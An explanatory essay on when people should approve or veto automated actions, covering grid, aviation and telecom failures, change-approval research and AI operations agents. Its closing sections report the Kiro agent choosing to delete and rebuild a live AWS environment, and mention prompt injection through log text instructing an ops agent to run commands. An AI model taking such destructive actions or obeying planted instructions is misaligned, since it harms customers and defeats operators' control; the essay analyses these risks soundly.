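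The 30 minutes are a design assumption, not a measured reaction time. Operators may act sooner, but the designer cannot count on it when showing that the plant is safe. The practice protects the plant if operators do nothing, but not if they take a harmful action early, as at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency cooling within minutes.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

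The 2025 blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal shows what can happen when a manual control has to keep up with a fast failure. The fullest account is the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators. It describes the blackout as Europe's first caused by excessive voltage.

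Voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded high-voltage lines. Grid operators keep it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Generators and shunt reactors can both do this. Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high and disconnect when it is low.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that power and voltage swung up and down in two episodes of oscillation during the half-hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures also raised the voltage. The table combines the panel's times with Power Magazine's.

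| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation, across continental Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points; large wind and solar plants in Spain cut output by about 500 MW over the next 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
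| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand, and had disconnected some minutes earlier when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The panel found that the "processing time" of manual switching kept operators from connecting the rest. Its briefing gives no figure for this, but only 57 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, and the grid began to separate 22 seconds later.

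According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), the operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Some conventional power stations were providing less than 75% of what the grid operator had requested.

Other controls were automatic, and several made matters worse. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When these plants reduced output, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Protective equipment then disconnected generators to shield them from the high voltage, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage for the others. pv magazine reports that some of this equipment acted below the voltages that the regulations specified. Automatic load shedding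 also started, but it could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage, because disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

Automatic switching of the reactors could have connected the remaining 42% much faster, but it might not have prevented the blackout. It would have needed suitable settings. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main grid, and the voltage was below 420 when the final rise began, so a controller that waited for 435 might have acted only seconds before the generators disconnected. The investigators also could not establish why some generators disconnected, because several owners had no fault records, so any estimate of the effect of faster switching is uncertain.

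Earlier decisions, which people had time to make, might have mattered more. The panel dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, two hours before the collapse. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Aelec, an association of electricity companies, says that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ran the system that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large rotating generators, which can help to steady the voltage) despite earlier warnings. Aelec has an interest in blaming the grid operator. Red Eléctrica denies wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), and the panel was not asked to assign liability.

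The panel recommended changes to the information people receive and to automatic equipment. According to pv magazine, it called for better real-time monitoring, a normal operating range of 380 to 420 kilovolts across Europe, and a review of the settings at which generators disconnect. It also wanted plants to respond actively to voltage instead of using fixed power factors, and wanted load shedding to adapt to conditions. Spain has begun switching to active voltage control. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, reports that 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts of eligible renewable plant could provide voltage control by the end of October 2026.

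Some grid failures develop more slowly. In the incident described in ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a broken wire disconnected a major line, and overloads began to grow a couple of minutes later. That may be enough time for a dispatcher to carry out a prepared response, but hardly enough to devise one.

### How well do pilots follow urgent advice?

Researchers can study responses to urgent advice more closely in aviation, because radar records what each aircraft does after its pilot receives the advice. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If it predicts a possible collision, it gives a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "level off", which the pilot normally carries out by hand.

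Designers allow the pilot five seconds to react. An aircraft in level flight then needs about 3.1 seconds of normal acceleration to reach the required vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. Even a perfect response therefore takes just over eight seconds.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories from 12 months of radar recordings over the busiest part of Europe. Michalski and Drozdowski work for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management. Their first method checked only whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, while their second allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration.

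| Share of advisories followed correctly | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Required speed only | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Allowing for reaction and acceleration | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The choice of method matters even more for the most alarming result, the share of responses that went the wrong way. After eight seconds, that share was 34% by the first method but only 1% by the second. Much of the difference came from aircraft that were still climbing or descending after their pilots were advised to level off. Under the second method, another 31% of responses were in the right direction but too weak, and 9% were classed as no response. So most of the failures were slow or weak responses, and few pilots clearly did the opposite of what the system advised.

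Pilots did worse when the advice was to climb or descend. After eight seconds, they were correctly following about a quarter of those advisories by the first method and just under a third by the second. More time did not help much, and after 12 seconds the figure was about a quarter by both methods.

These figures do not show how many collisions the poor responses nearly caused. Nearly two-thirds of the advisories were to level off, typically when an aircraft was approaching its assigned altitude fast and would have levelled off anyway. Pilots may learn from such cases that a slow response does little harm. Michalski and Drozdowski could analyse only a few close encounters. In the four cases where pilots followed an advisory to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically, compared with 60 feet in the two cases where pilots did the opposite.

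Some pilots deliberately reject the advice. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, which summarizes a survey of 3,800 pilots, reports that the main reason is that they can see the other aircraft. A pilot who sees it turning away has information that TCAS lacks. But the pilot may also misjudge its path or be looking at a different aircraft.

Others receive conflicting instructions. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes a similar case without a collision, in which a Boeing 737 pilot kept descending on a controller's instruction despite advice to climb. The other aircraft descended so far in response that it came into conflict with a third. An operator who has seconds to act needs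 to know beforehand which instruction takes priority.

### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus offers a function that flies the advisory automatically if the autopilot is on. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, explains that the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds and aims slightly beyond the required vertical speed, so the crew can see the aircraft responding. In simulations by SESAR JU, a European air traffic research partnership, automatic responses brought significant safety benefits if they began within four seconds, but Airbus's can take up to five.

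Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews of its A350 and A380 aircraft left the autopilot on in 91% of cases. This figure measures acceptance of the function, not how much further apart the aircraft passed.

Airbus has also reduced the number of advisories with another function, which slows an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned altitude if traffic is close by. TCAS is then less likely to predict a collision, so the pilot has fewer urgent decisions to make. A grid operator does something similar by keeping more voltage control in reserve.

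### From warning to recovery in the F-16

The reason for moving from advice to action was clearer for the F-16 fighter, whose pilot may be unable to respond at all. Earlier systems warned pilots that they were about to hit the ground, but a warning cannot help a pilot who has fainted during a tight turn, and it may do little for one who is absorbed in attacking a target or has lost track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

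In 2014 the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. By 2019 Lockheed Martin had credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. In one incident, a student pilot had lost consciousness and his aircraft was diving while his instructor radioed him from another aircraft to recover.

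The manufacturer's count is not a controlled comparison, but there is little doubt about what would have happened to the student without the automation. The record is much weaker evidence that automation flies better than an alert pilot, because the designers tried to keep the system from interfering with alert pilots.

They required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot's mission, and to avoid collisions. It therefore waits until almost the last moment when a recovery would succeed. An attentive pilot would normally have pulled up by then, and the pilot can also override the recovery. Because the system waits this long, it needs an accurate map and an accurate estimate of the aircraft's position.

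An F-16 near the ground can nearly always roll upright and climb, but a power grid or chemical plant seldom has a last resort that works so reliably. In Spain, the standard emergency response to a power shortage was to cut off customers, which was the wrong response to excessive voltage.

### What silence means in veto mode

In veto mode, the system acts in time, but a person can still stop it before a countdown ends. The person has real control only if the countdown is long enough for them to understand the change and decide. An operator who needs a minute to understand a change has no real control over it if the countdown is 30 seconds.

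A longer countdown does not help if nobody is looking or if reviewers have too many notices to study, as CNN's sources said the FAA's liaisons did before the El Dorado work. Suppose that 1% of changes are bad, and that an operator who examines them stops 60% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. A change that the operator explicitly approves then has a 0.41% chance of being bad. If the operator looks at only 30% of the announcements before time runs out, a change that goes ahead without objection has a 0.83% chance of being bad. That is almost as high as if nobody had reviewed any changes, even though the organisation's records may list every unopposed change as reviewed.

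An organisation can find out whether anybody is watching by asking the operator to confirm having seen each announcement, without asking for approval of the change. The Airbus procedure has a similar step, in which an early alert about nearby traffic arms the automatic response and the pilot flying calls out that it is armed. If the crew then leaves the autopilot on, this is better evidence of consent than silence from an unattended desk, although a crew that had no time to object would also leave it on.

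If no operator acknowledges a proposed change in time, the system should act or wait, whichever would do less harm. It can postpone a software patch, but it may have to relieve an overloaded power line without waiting for a reply. A countdown for objections should end early enough that a last-moment objection can still stop the change. If an operator's command takes ten seconds to reach a valve, for example, the countdown should end at least ten seconds before the valve is due to open.

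### Fast action on a false reading

An automatic system can also act quickly on bad information. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that relied on one sensor at a time lowered the nose when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. False readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

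Pilots could stop the movements with a pair of cut-out switches. The crew that flew the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed did this, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The next crew did not use the switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but then could not move the control surface on the tail by hand at high speed. An override during an emergency is therefore also subject to the time condition, because the operator has to recognise that the automatic action is wrong, find the control and still have time for the correction to work.

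Engineers can reduce false activations by comparing several sensors. Suppose that each of three sensors has a 1% chance of falsely indicating danger. A system that acts on any one of them will act needlessly about 3% of the time. If it requires two to agree, the figure falls to about 0.03%:

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

If each sensor also has a 1% chance of missing a real danger, the two-out-of-three rule misses about 0.03% of dangers, compared with 1% for a single sensor. This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, so it doesn't cover a shared cause of failure, such as ice blocking all three.

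Operators may also have good reason to inhibit an automatic action in advance, when they know its assumptions will not hold. Pilots sometimes switch off resolution advisories during approaches to parallel runways, where they can see the other aircraft and expect it to be close. A technician about to test a pressure sensor may need to keep the test from shutting down a plant.

The danger is that people forget to remove the inhibition. Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights, or 0.6% of those they checked over 14 days, on which TCAS was set to give no resolution advisories for at least five minutes at higher altitudes. They believe most of these settings were mistakes, although some were probably equipment faults. Crews may not notice because the display still shows the surrounding traffic. An inhibition would be harder to forget if it expired after a set time and stayed visible to the operator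 until then.

The International Atomic Energy Agency requires that reactor designs prevent operators from compromising the protection system, but the designs must not counteract operators' correct actions. It is hard to tell harmful actions from correct ones during an accident. After Three Mile Island, American plants adopted written conditions that operators must confirm before they cut back emergency cooling, including that the water is safely below its boiling point. Operators can still stop a pump that has started on a false reading, but they must first check measurements other than the one that started it.

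## Does formal approval prevent failed changes?

Organisations usually have days or weeks to decide on a planned change, and most use some of that time for formal approval. There is little evidence that approval by people outside the team making the change lowers the failure rate. Most of the research covers ordinary software, but two telephone network failures show in more detail how a dangerous change can get through.

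### How organisations approve changes

An engineer usually starts by filling in a *change ticket*, which describes the work, its risks and the rollback plan. A person or a program then rates the change's risk. A low-risk change may need only *peer review*, in which a colleague checks it. A high-risk change usually goes to a *change advisory board*, a group that assesses, authorises and schedules changes. The work then takes place in a *maintenance window*, a period when few people use the system, such as early morning. Emergency changes, such as repairs during an outage, follow a shorter procedure.

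*Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed over a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes, which usually need a board's approval. Major changes are more complex to begin with, so the higher rate does not show that board approval makes changes riskier. Emergency changes get less scrutiny, but only 1.5% caused an incident. That figure may be too low, because firms may not have recorded a new incident when one was already open.

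Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. A high approval rate can be reasonable, since a perfect board would approve 95% of proposals if 5% were bad. But the firms averaged about 113 incidents each from major changes, so most boards probably had bad changes to find. A board that rejects nothing can still help if engineers prepare more carefully for it or withdraw weak proposals beforehand. The FCA suggests that many boards work more like flight control, which would mean they mainly keep changes from interfering with each other.

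### What DORA found

DORA is a Google research programme on DevOps, the practice of combining software development and operations. Its *State of DevOps 2019* reports that people were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes at their organisation needed approval from a board or senior manager. DORA found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that approvals slow down releases, which leads teams to release larger, riskier batches of changes less often.

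The performance rating partly measures speed, which any extra approval tends to reduce. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, which came from the same research programme, reports speed and failures separately. According to the passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, external approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. The book's conclusion that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all" is stronger than a correlation can support.

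DORA itself notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. Organisations with unreliable systems may therefore have more approvals, which could hide a real benefit of approval.

The data are also self-reported. DORA's *Survey Questions* includes statements such as "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager prior to implementation." An engineer may know this rule well but have only a rough idea of how many changes fail. Google's listing for the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) gives a figure of over 31,000 professionals, but this covers six years of surveys, and DORA created its measures of light and heavy approval only for the 2019 report.

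The 2019 report also says that earlier research found heavy approval to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavy approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the report cites the same 2014 survey as consistent with a finding of no such benefit.

DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 findings. A separate survey by the analyst firm Forrester, reported in *The New Change Management*, had similar results. In that survey, sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or the failure rate, though effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability.

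The FCA's figures come from firms' own records of changes and incidents, so they depend less on memory. Firms with longer-standing governance arrangements had fewer failures, as did those that made smaller, more frequent releases. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps had slightly more failures, but the FCA had data from too few firms to draw a conclusion. Governance covers much more than boards, so these results do not contradict DORA's. Both sets of results support small releases, and neither shows that board approval lowers the failure rate.

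### Does this apply to safety-critical systems?

A defender of approval boards could argue that findings about software teams don't apply well to grids and railways, where mistakes are usually harder to undo. Some changes, such as replacing a transformer, also can't be made in small steps, and firms told the FCA that this was true of many major changes.

The failure rate can also hide a board's main benefit. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year and 17 of them would fail without a board, one of them catastrophically. If the board stops only the catastrophic one, the failure rate falls from 1.7% to 1.6%. A survey would be unlikely to detect this difference, although the board might have saved lives.

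These are good reasons not to abolish boards in safety-critical work on DORA's evidence alone, but they do not show that boards catch catastrophic errors. An organisation could check this by planting errors in proposals or recording what each review changed.

### A falling risk rating at Rogers

On 8 July 2022, an upgrade at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, cut off mobile, home telephone and internet services for more than 12 million customers, many of whom could not call emergency services. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter from some routers while tidying up their configuration. The filter had limited the routing information that these routers passed to the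 core of the network. Without it, too much routing information reached the core routers, which became overloaded and began failing within two minutes.

Rogers rated the initial change "High" risk and subsequent ones "Medium". Its algorithm then took earlier successes into account and lowered the rating to "Low" for the change that failed, so that change did not require extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or a laboratory test. Xona Partners found that the "Low" rating went against industry practice, which treats such routing changes as high-risk.

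Like the 68 installations before the El Dorado job, the earlier successes were weak evidence that the change was safe, because they had not tested what would happen without the filter. Lowering the rating would make more sense for a patch that had already worked on hundreds of identical machines.

Higher-level approval might not have caught the error either, because Rogers already audited configuration changes and the audit missed it. A laboratory test would probably have been more useful if the laboratory had reproduced the volume of routing information on the real network. The core routers also had no limit on how much of this information they would accept. Xona Partners concluded that such a limit could have prevented the failure.

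Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, so engineers could not easily tell which one to reverse. At first they concentrated on the core routers. They had also lost remote access to the equipment and its error logs, and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

Rogers has since introduced a new scoring algorithm, which Xona Partners says would have rated the change "High". This is weak evidence that the algorithm works, because Rogers designed it after the outage. The published review redacts how it works, and Xona Partners says that only use will show how good it is.

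### Missed steps and alarms at Optus

Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, also made a series of successful changes before a harmful one. On 18 September 2025, its contractor Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades had gone well. During the 16th upgrade, an engineer isolated the firewall without rerouting its traffic. Ordinary calls switched to another path automatically, but emergency calls did not.

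During the Optus outage, about 75% of more than 600 emergency calls failed over 14 hours, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that the outage was linked to two deaths, while a statement to parliament by the federal communications department, DITRDCSA, puts the number at three.

Kerry Schott led an independent review for the Optus board. The table is based on the review's findings as listed and quoted in *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about system failures.

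| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Impact meetings | Some engineers did not attend |
| Work plan | It did not clearly include rerouting the traffic |
| Choice of procedure | Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that lacked the rerouting step |
| Peer review | Three Nokia engineers did not notice the missing step |
| Risk rating | Staff rated the change "no impact" but "urgent"; the equipment inventory listed the firewall as low-risk |
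| Alarms during the work | Nokia dismissed an alert as a side effect of the upgrade; Optus asked Nokia about another, but nobody investigated further |
| Checks afterwards | Engineers did not notice that more calls were failing |
| Monitoring | Optus counted emergency calls nationally, which hid the regional failures |

Schott attributed the mistakes to carelessness and failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer carried out the procedure that Nokia had selected and reviewed. According to the review, the engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution. Earlier upgrades of the same type had been done without isolating the equipment. The precaution created the danger because the plan did not reroute the traffic.

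The three reviewers read the same incomplete procedure and probably all expected another routine upgrade, so their reviews were not independent checks. Nokia might have learned more by asking one of them to trace the path an emergency call would take after the firewall was isolated.

The review called the engineers' failure to investigate the alerts astounding. Surfing Complexity replies that alerts during maintenance are often ambiguous. Engineers could reduce this ambiguity by listing the expected alerts before the work starts and stopping if any others appear.

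Working at night may also have made the fault harder to see, because the affected customers made fewer than one emergency call a minute on average, and probably even fewer after midnight. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that, according to Optus's chief executive, the company's measurements showed nothing abnormal after the change, and the company did not specifically monitor emergency calls. With 75% of calls failing, three test calls would have had a 98% chance of revealing the fault, if each call failed independently.

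An earlier fix may have contributed to the harm. Optus had cut the connection time limit for emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 seconds to help certain phones retry failed calls. Schott found no other significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls. Someone reviewing only the firewall upgrade would have had little reason to consider the time limit.

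### The US outages of November 2026

Within about a week in November 2026, outages hit air traffic, Microsoft's email service, several large banks, Apple's payment service and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). None of the organisations called its outage an attack. Most blamed system upgrades that went wrong, The Wall Street Journal reported, and administration officials said the outages were not connected. The nationwide ground stop followed the installation of a router, not a security patch.

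*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a different explanation, which The Washington Sun attributed to three anonymous people familiar with private talks between members of Congress, bank executives and the NSA. They said the banks and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for security flaws that AI models had found. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not independently verified this.

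*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. This supports the anonymous account, but Warner's office may have learned it from the same talks. A public technical report from one of the banks would be much better evidence.

Outside experts found the explanation plausible. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to a "deluge of patches". Amit Shah, who heads an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to fully test every update. Their comments describe a general problem but do not establish the cause of any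 particular outage.

The officials and the banks could both be right. Several organisations could each install a bad patch in the same week, with no technical connection between the failures, because all were under pressure to install many fixes quickly. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to the Journal's figures.

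### How much work is a flood of fixes?

Suppose an organisation has to review 1,200 fixes in a month and each review takes 30 minutes. The reviews take 600 hours, which is a month's work for four people. If testing takes another two hours per fix, the organisation needs 16 more people. A single reviewer covering all 1,200 fixes in a month would have about seven minutes for each.

More changes would cause more incidents even if nobody rushed. At the average rate in the FCA's data, 1,200 separate changes would cause about 19 incidents, and customers would notice two or three of them. A rise in outages therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers became careless.

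### What can an overloaded organisation do?

The most direct response is to hire more reviewers, but those who know the system are harder to hire. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos AI model, in addition to 3,000 internal staff. New contractors add working hours, but they will not know which old payment system depends on a particular server. DORA's guidance makes the same objection to central boards, whose members may be too far from a change to understand its effects.

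Batching reduces the number of separate reviews, tests and restarts, but it makes a bad fix more likely in each batch. If each fix has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, a batch of 100 has about an 80% chance of containing at least one bad fix, compared with 15% for a batch of 10. Engineers then have to find the bad fix, as at Rogers. They can't safely do this by removing fixes from a live telephone network, but if they can reproduce the fault in a laboratory, they can halve the possible causes with each test and find a single bad fix among 100 in about seven tests.

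Sorting fixes by risk saves review time. If reviewers spend two hours on each of the riskiest 120 fixes and five minutes on each of the others, the work takes 330 hours instead of 600. But Rogers and Optus both rated dangerous changes as low risk. A rating should depend on what the equipment does and what would happen if the change failed. An organisation could lower a rating because of earlier successes only if those involved the same change under similar conditions. It could also fully review a random sample of changes rated low risk to find out how often the ratings are wrong.

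Automated testing can check every fix equally thoroughly. DORA recommends combining it with peer review. The FCA found that firms using more automation and making more frequent changes had higher success rates, though these firms also tended to have newer technology. Like a dry run, automated tests can miss faults that arise only on the live system. They are therefore most useful for routine software fixes, and could leave people more time for changes to equipment that the laboratory cannot reproduce.

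Delay gives people time to review and test, but leaves a known flaw open to attackers, who may have similar AI tools. Suppose installing a fix today has a 1.6% chance of causing an outage, and a week of testing would reduce this to 0.6%. If an attack would do as much harm as an outage, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack during that week is below 1%. If an attack would do ten times as much harm, the limit is 0.1%. A staged rollout is a compromise in which some machines get the fix immediately and the others wait.

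Organisations can also shorten the wait by using an emergency procedure, but this becomes risky if most fixes qualify. In the FCA's data, emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total, though the share was almost 20% at some firms. DORA suggests making the normal procedure fast enough for emergencies. A week's delay may be safer than any emergency procedure for a control computer with no outside connection, while a flaw that anyone can reach over the internet may need fixing the same day.

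## What happens when the adviser is a language-model agent?

Organisations can give some work to AI agents when they have more alerts and fixes than their engineers can handle. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and generates text in response to a request. An *agent* connects a language model to tools, such as a log search or a command line, and lets the model use them repeatedly until it finishes a task. An *operations agent* looks after a running computer service or network.

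### One incident, from alert to restart

Microsoft offers an operations agent called Azure SRE Agent for services that run on its Azure cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) To show how the agent works, Microsoft describes an incident that starts at 3:47 a.m.:

1. A monitoring service raises an alert about high memory use in an application, and the agent acknowledges it.
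2. The agent reads the measurements. Memory use is at 94% and has been climbing for about two hours. It also checks whether anyone has recently installed a new version of the software, and nobody has.
3. It searches its notes on past incidents and finds that a restart resolved a similar problem in January.
4. It proposes another restart, lists this evidence and displays two buttons, Approve and Deny.
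5. If an engineer approves, the agent restarts the application and reads the memory again. The reading is now 42%, so the agent marks the incident as resolved.

The final check is weak, because a restart normally clears an application's memory whatever was filling it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release stores data without ever deleting it. A restart helps for a while, but only going back to the old release removes the fault. In Microsoft's example, the agent cites the January restart as a reason for another one. An engineer could equally take it as a sign that restarting did not fix the problem.

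AWS has a similar product, the DevOps Agent. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, it starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives, determines a cause and proposes a plan to fix it. In one AWS example, a database starts limiting requests, and the agent connects this to a code change that went live 47 minutes earlier. AWS estimates that an engineer might need 30 minutes to make the same connection, but this figure is illustrative, not measured.

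### Which actions need approval?

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two main run modes, an advisory one called Review and an automated one called Autonomous. In Review mode, only the agent's administrators can approve an action, and the approval buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval. A team that wants to control those actions has to set up separate checks.

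The default settings make it easy to end up in Autonomous mode by accident. The agent-wide default is Review mode, but this applies only where a team has not set a mode for a particular plan or task. Incident response plans start in Autonomous mode, although Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on production systems, the ones customers use. A team that writes such a plan for a production system and keeps the default would therefore have no approval step, contrary to Microsoft's advice. In July 2025, Microsoft still told users that the agent needed their approval for any action it took on their behalf.

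Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode, watching the recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switching to Autonomous mode for the patterns that the team consistently approves. Because this rule is based on approvals rather than the results of the changes, an engineer who approved everything without reading it would soon make every pattern eligible for automatic execution.

Permissions are a separate control. The agent starts with read-only permission, and a team has to grant it permission to change anything. That permission can cover a single application or a whole subscription. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, it asks to borrow a user's. Microsoft also blocks some commands in both modes, including all deletions and anything involving the store for passwords and keys. These blocks are a simple safety envelope that would stop an agent from deleting a database, but not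 from changing a setting to a value that takes the database offline.

AWS was slower to let its agent make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, notes that the agent did not gain write permission until 25 August 2026, after a series of updates that extended what it could read. The permissions in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) are for "operator-approved mutations or elevated actions". According to AWS's *Document history*, operators have been able since December to run a plan one stage at a time, stop it partway and roll back its changes. An operator can then check the result of the first stage before approving the second, which is safer than approving five commands at once.

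### How agents differ from older automation

The cooling controller in the Trane trials could choose values for 12 settings, and a protective relay can only open a breaker. But Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that isn't blocked. Engineers cannot test every action of such an agent in advance or set a specific limit for each, so they depend more on safety envelopes that forbid certain results.

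An agent can also respond to the same alert with different actions. Microsoft presents this as an advantage over scripts, which run the same commands regardless of the circumstances. Its agent might restart an application in one case and give it more capacity in another, depending on the evidence and what it has stored about past incidents. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even identical evidence can produce different proposals. Twenty successful responses to an alert are therefore weaker evidence that the next will succeed than they would be for a script.

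An agent's proposal comes with a fluent explanation. This can help an engineer who checks its specific claims, such as "no recent deployments". But the explanation contains only the evidence the agent selected, and an engineer may rely on it instead of looking at anything else. In the automation bias experiments, people followed wrong advice mainly because they did not check other sources.

Agents also depend on documents that people wrote for each other. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, and attributes a crash to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. Amazon disputes AI's role, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that a user error unrelated to AI caused it (Fortune, 2026). Internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in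 a "trend of incidents", but the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss them. People follow outdated documents too, as Nokia's engineers did at Optus, but an agent that has only the page to go on may be less able than an experienced engineer to tell that it is old.

The text an agent reads can contain instructions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks through text among the threats to operations agents. For example, an attacker who can write to a log might add an instruction to run a command. False readings can mislead a controller that reads only temperatures, but they can't give it a new goal.

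Finally, agents often work with a person's permissions. Organisations give engineers broad access partly because they trust engineers to use very little of it. An agent with the same access may use any of it, and both of the following incidents began this way.

### The Kiro outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, went down for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, carry out changes, and that Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it.

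Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon employees also described an earlier outage involving another of the company's AI tools, Q Developer, but Amazon said no second event had affected AWS.

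Two approval steps could have stopped the deletion. Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, unless the user has configured it otherwise. According to the Financial Times, AWS would also normally require a second person's approval for such a change, but the engineers in both incidents did not need it. AWS gave the AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, so the deletion went ahead without a second approval. It is less clear whether Kiro requested authorisation. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that they had switched off its requests, but an engineer could also have approved the deletion without understanding it.

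The two explanations are mostly compatible, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon could be right that a person with the same role might have done equal damage, but a person might have been less likely to choose deletion as a repair. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, it would have to compare the failure rates of similar changes made with and without them.

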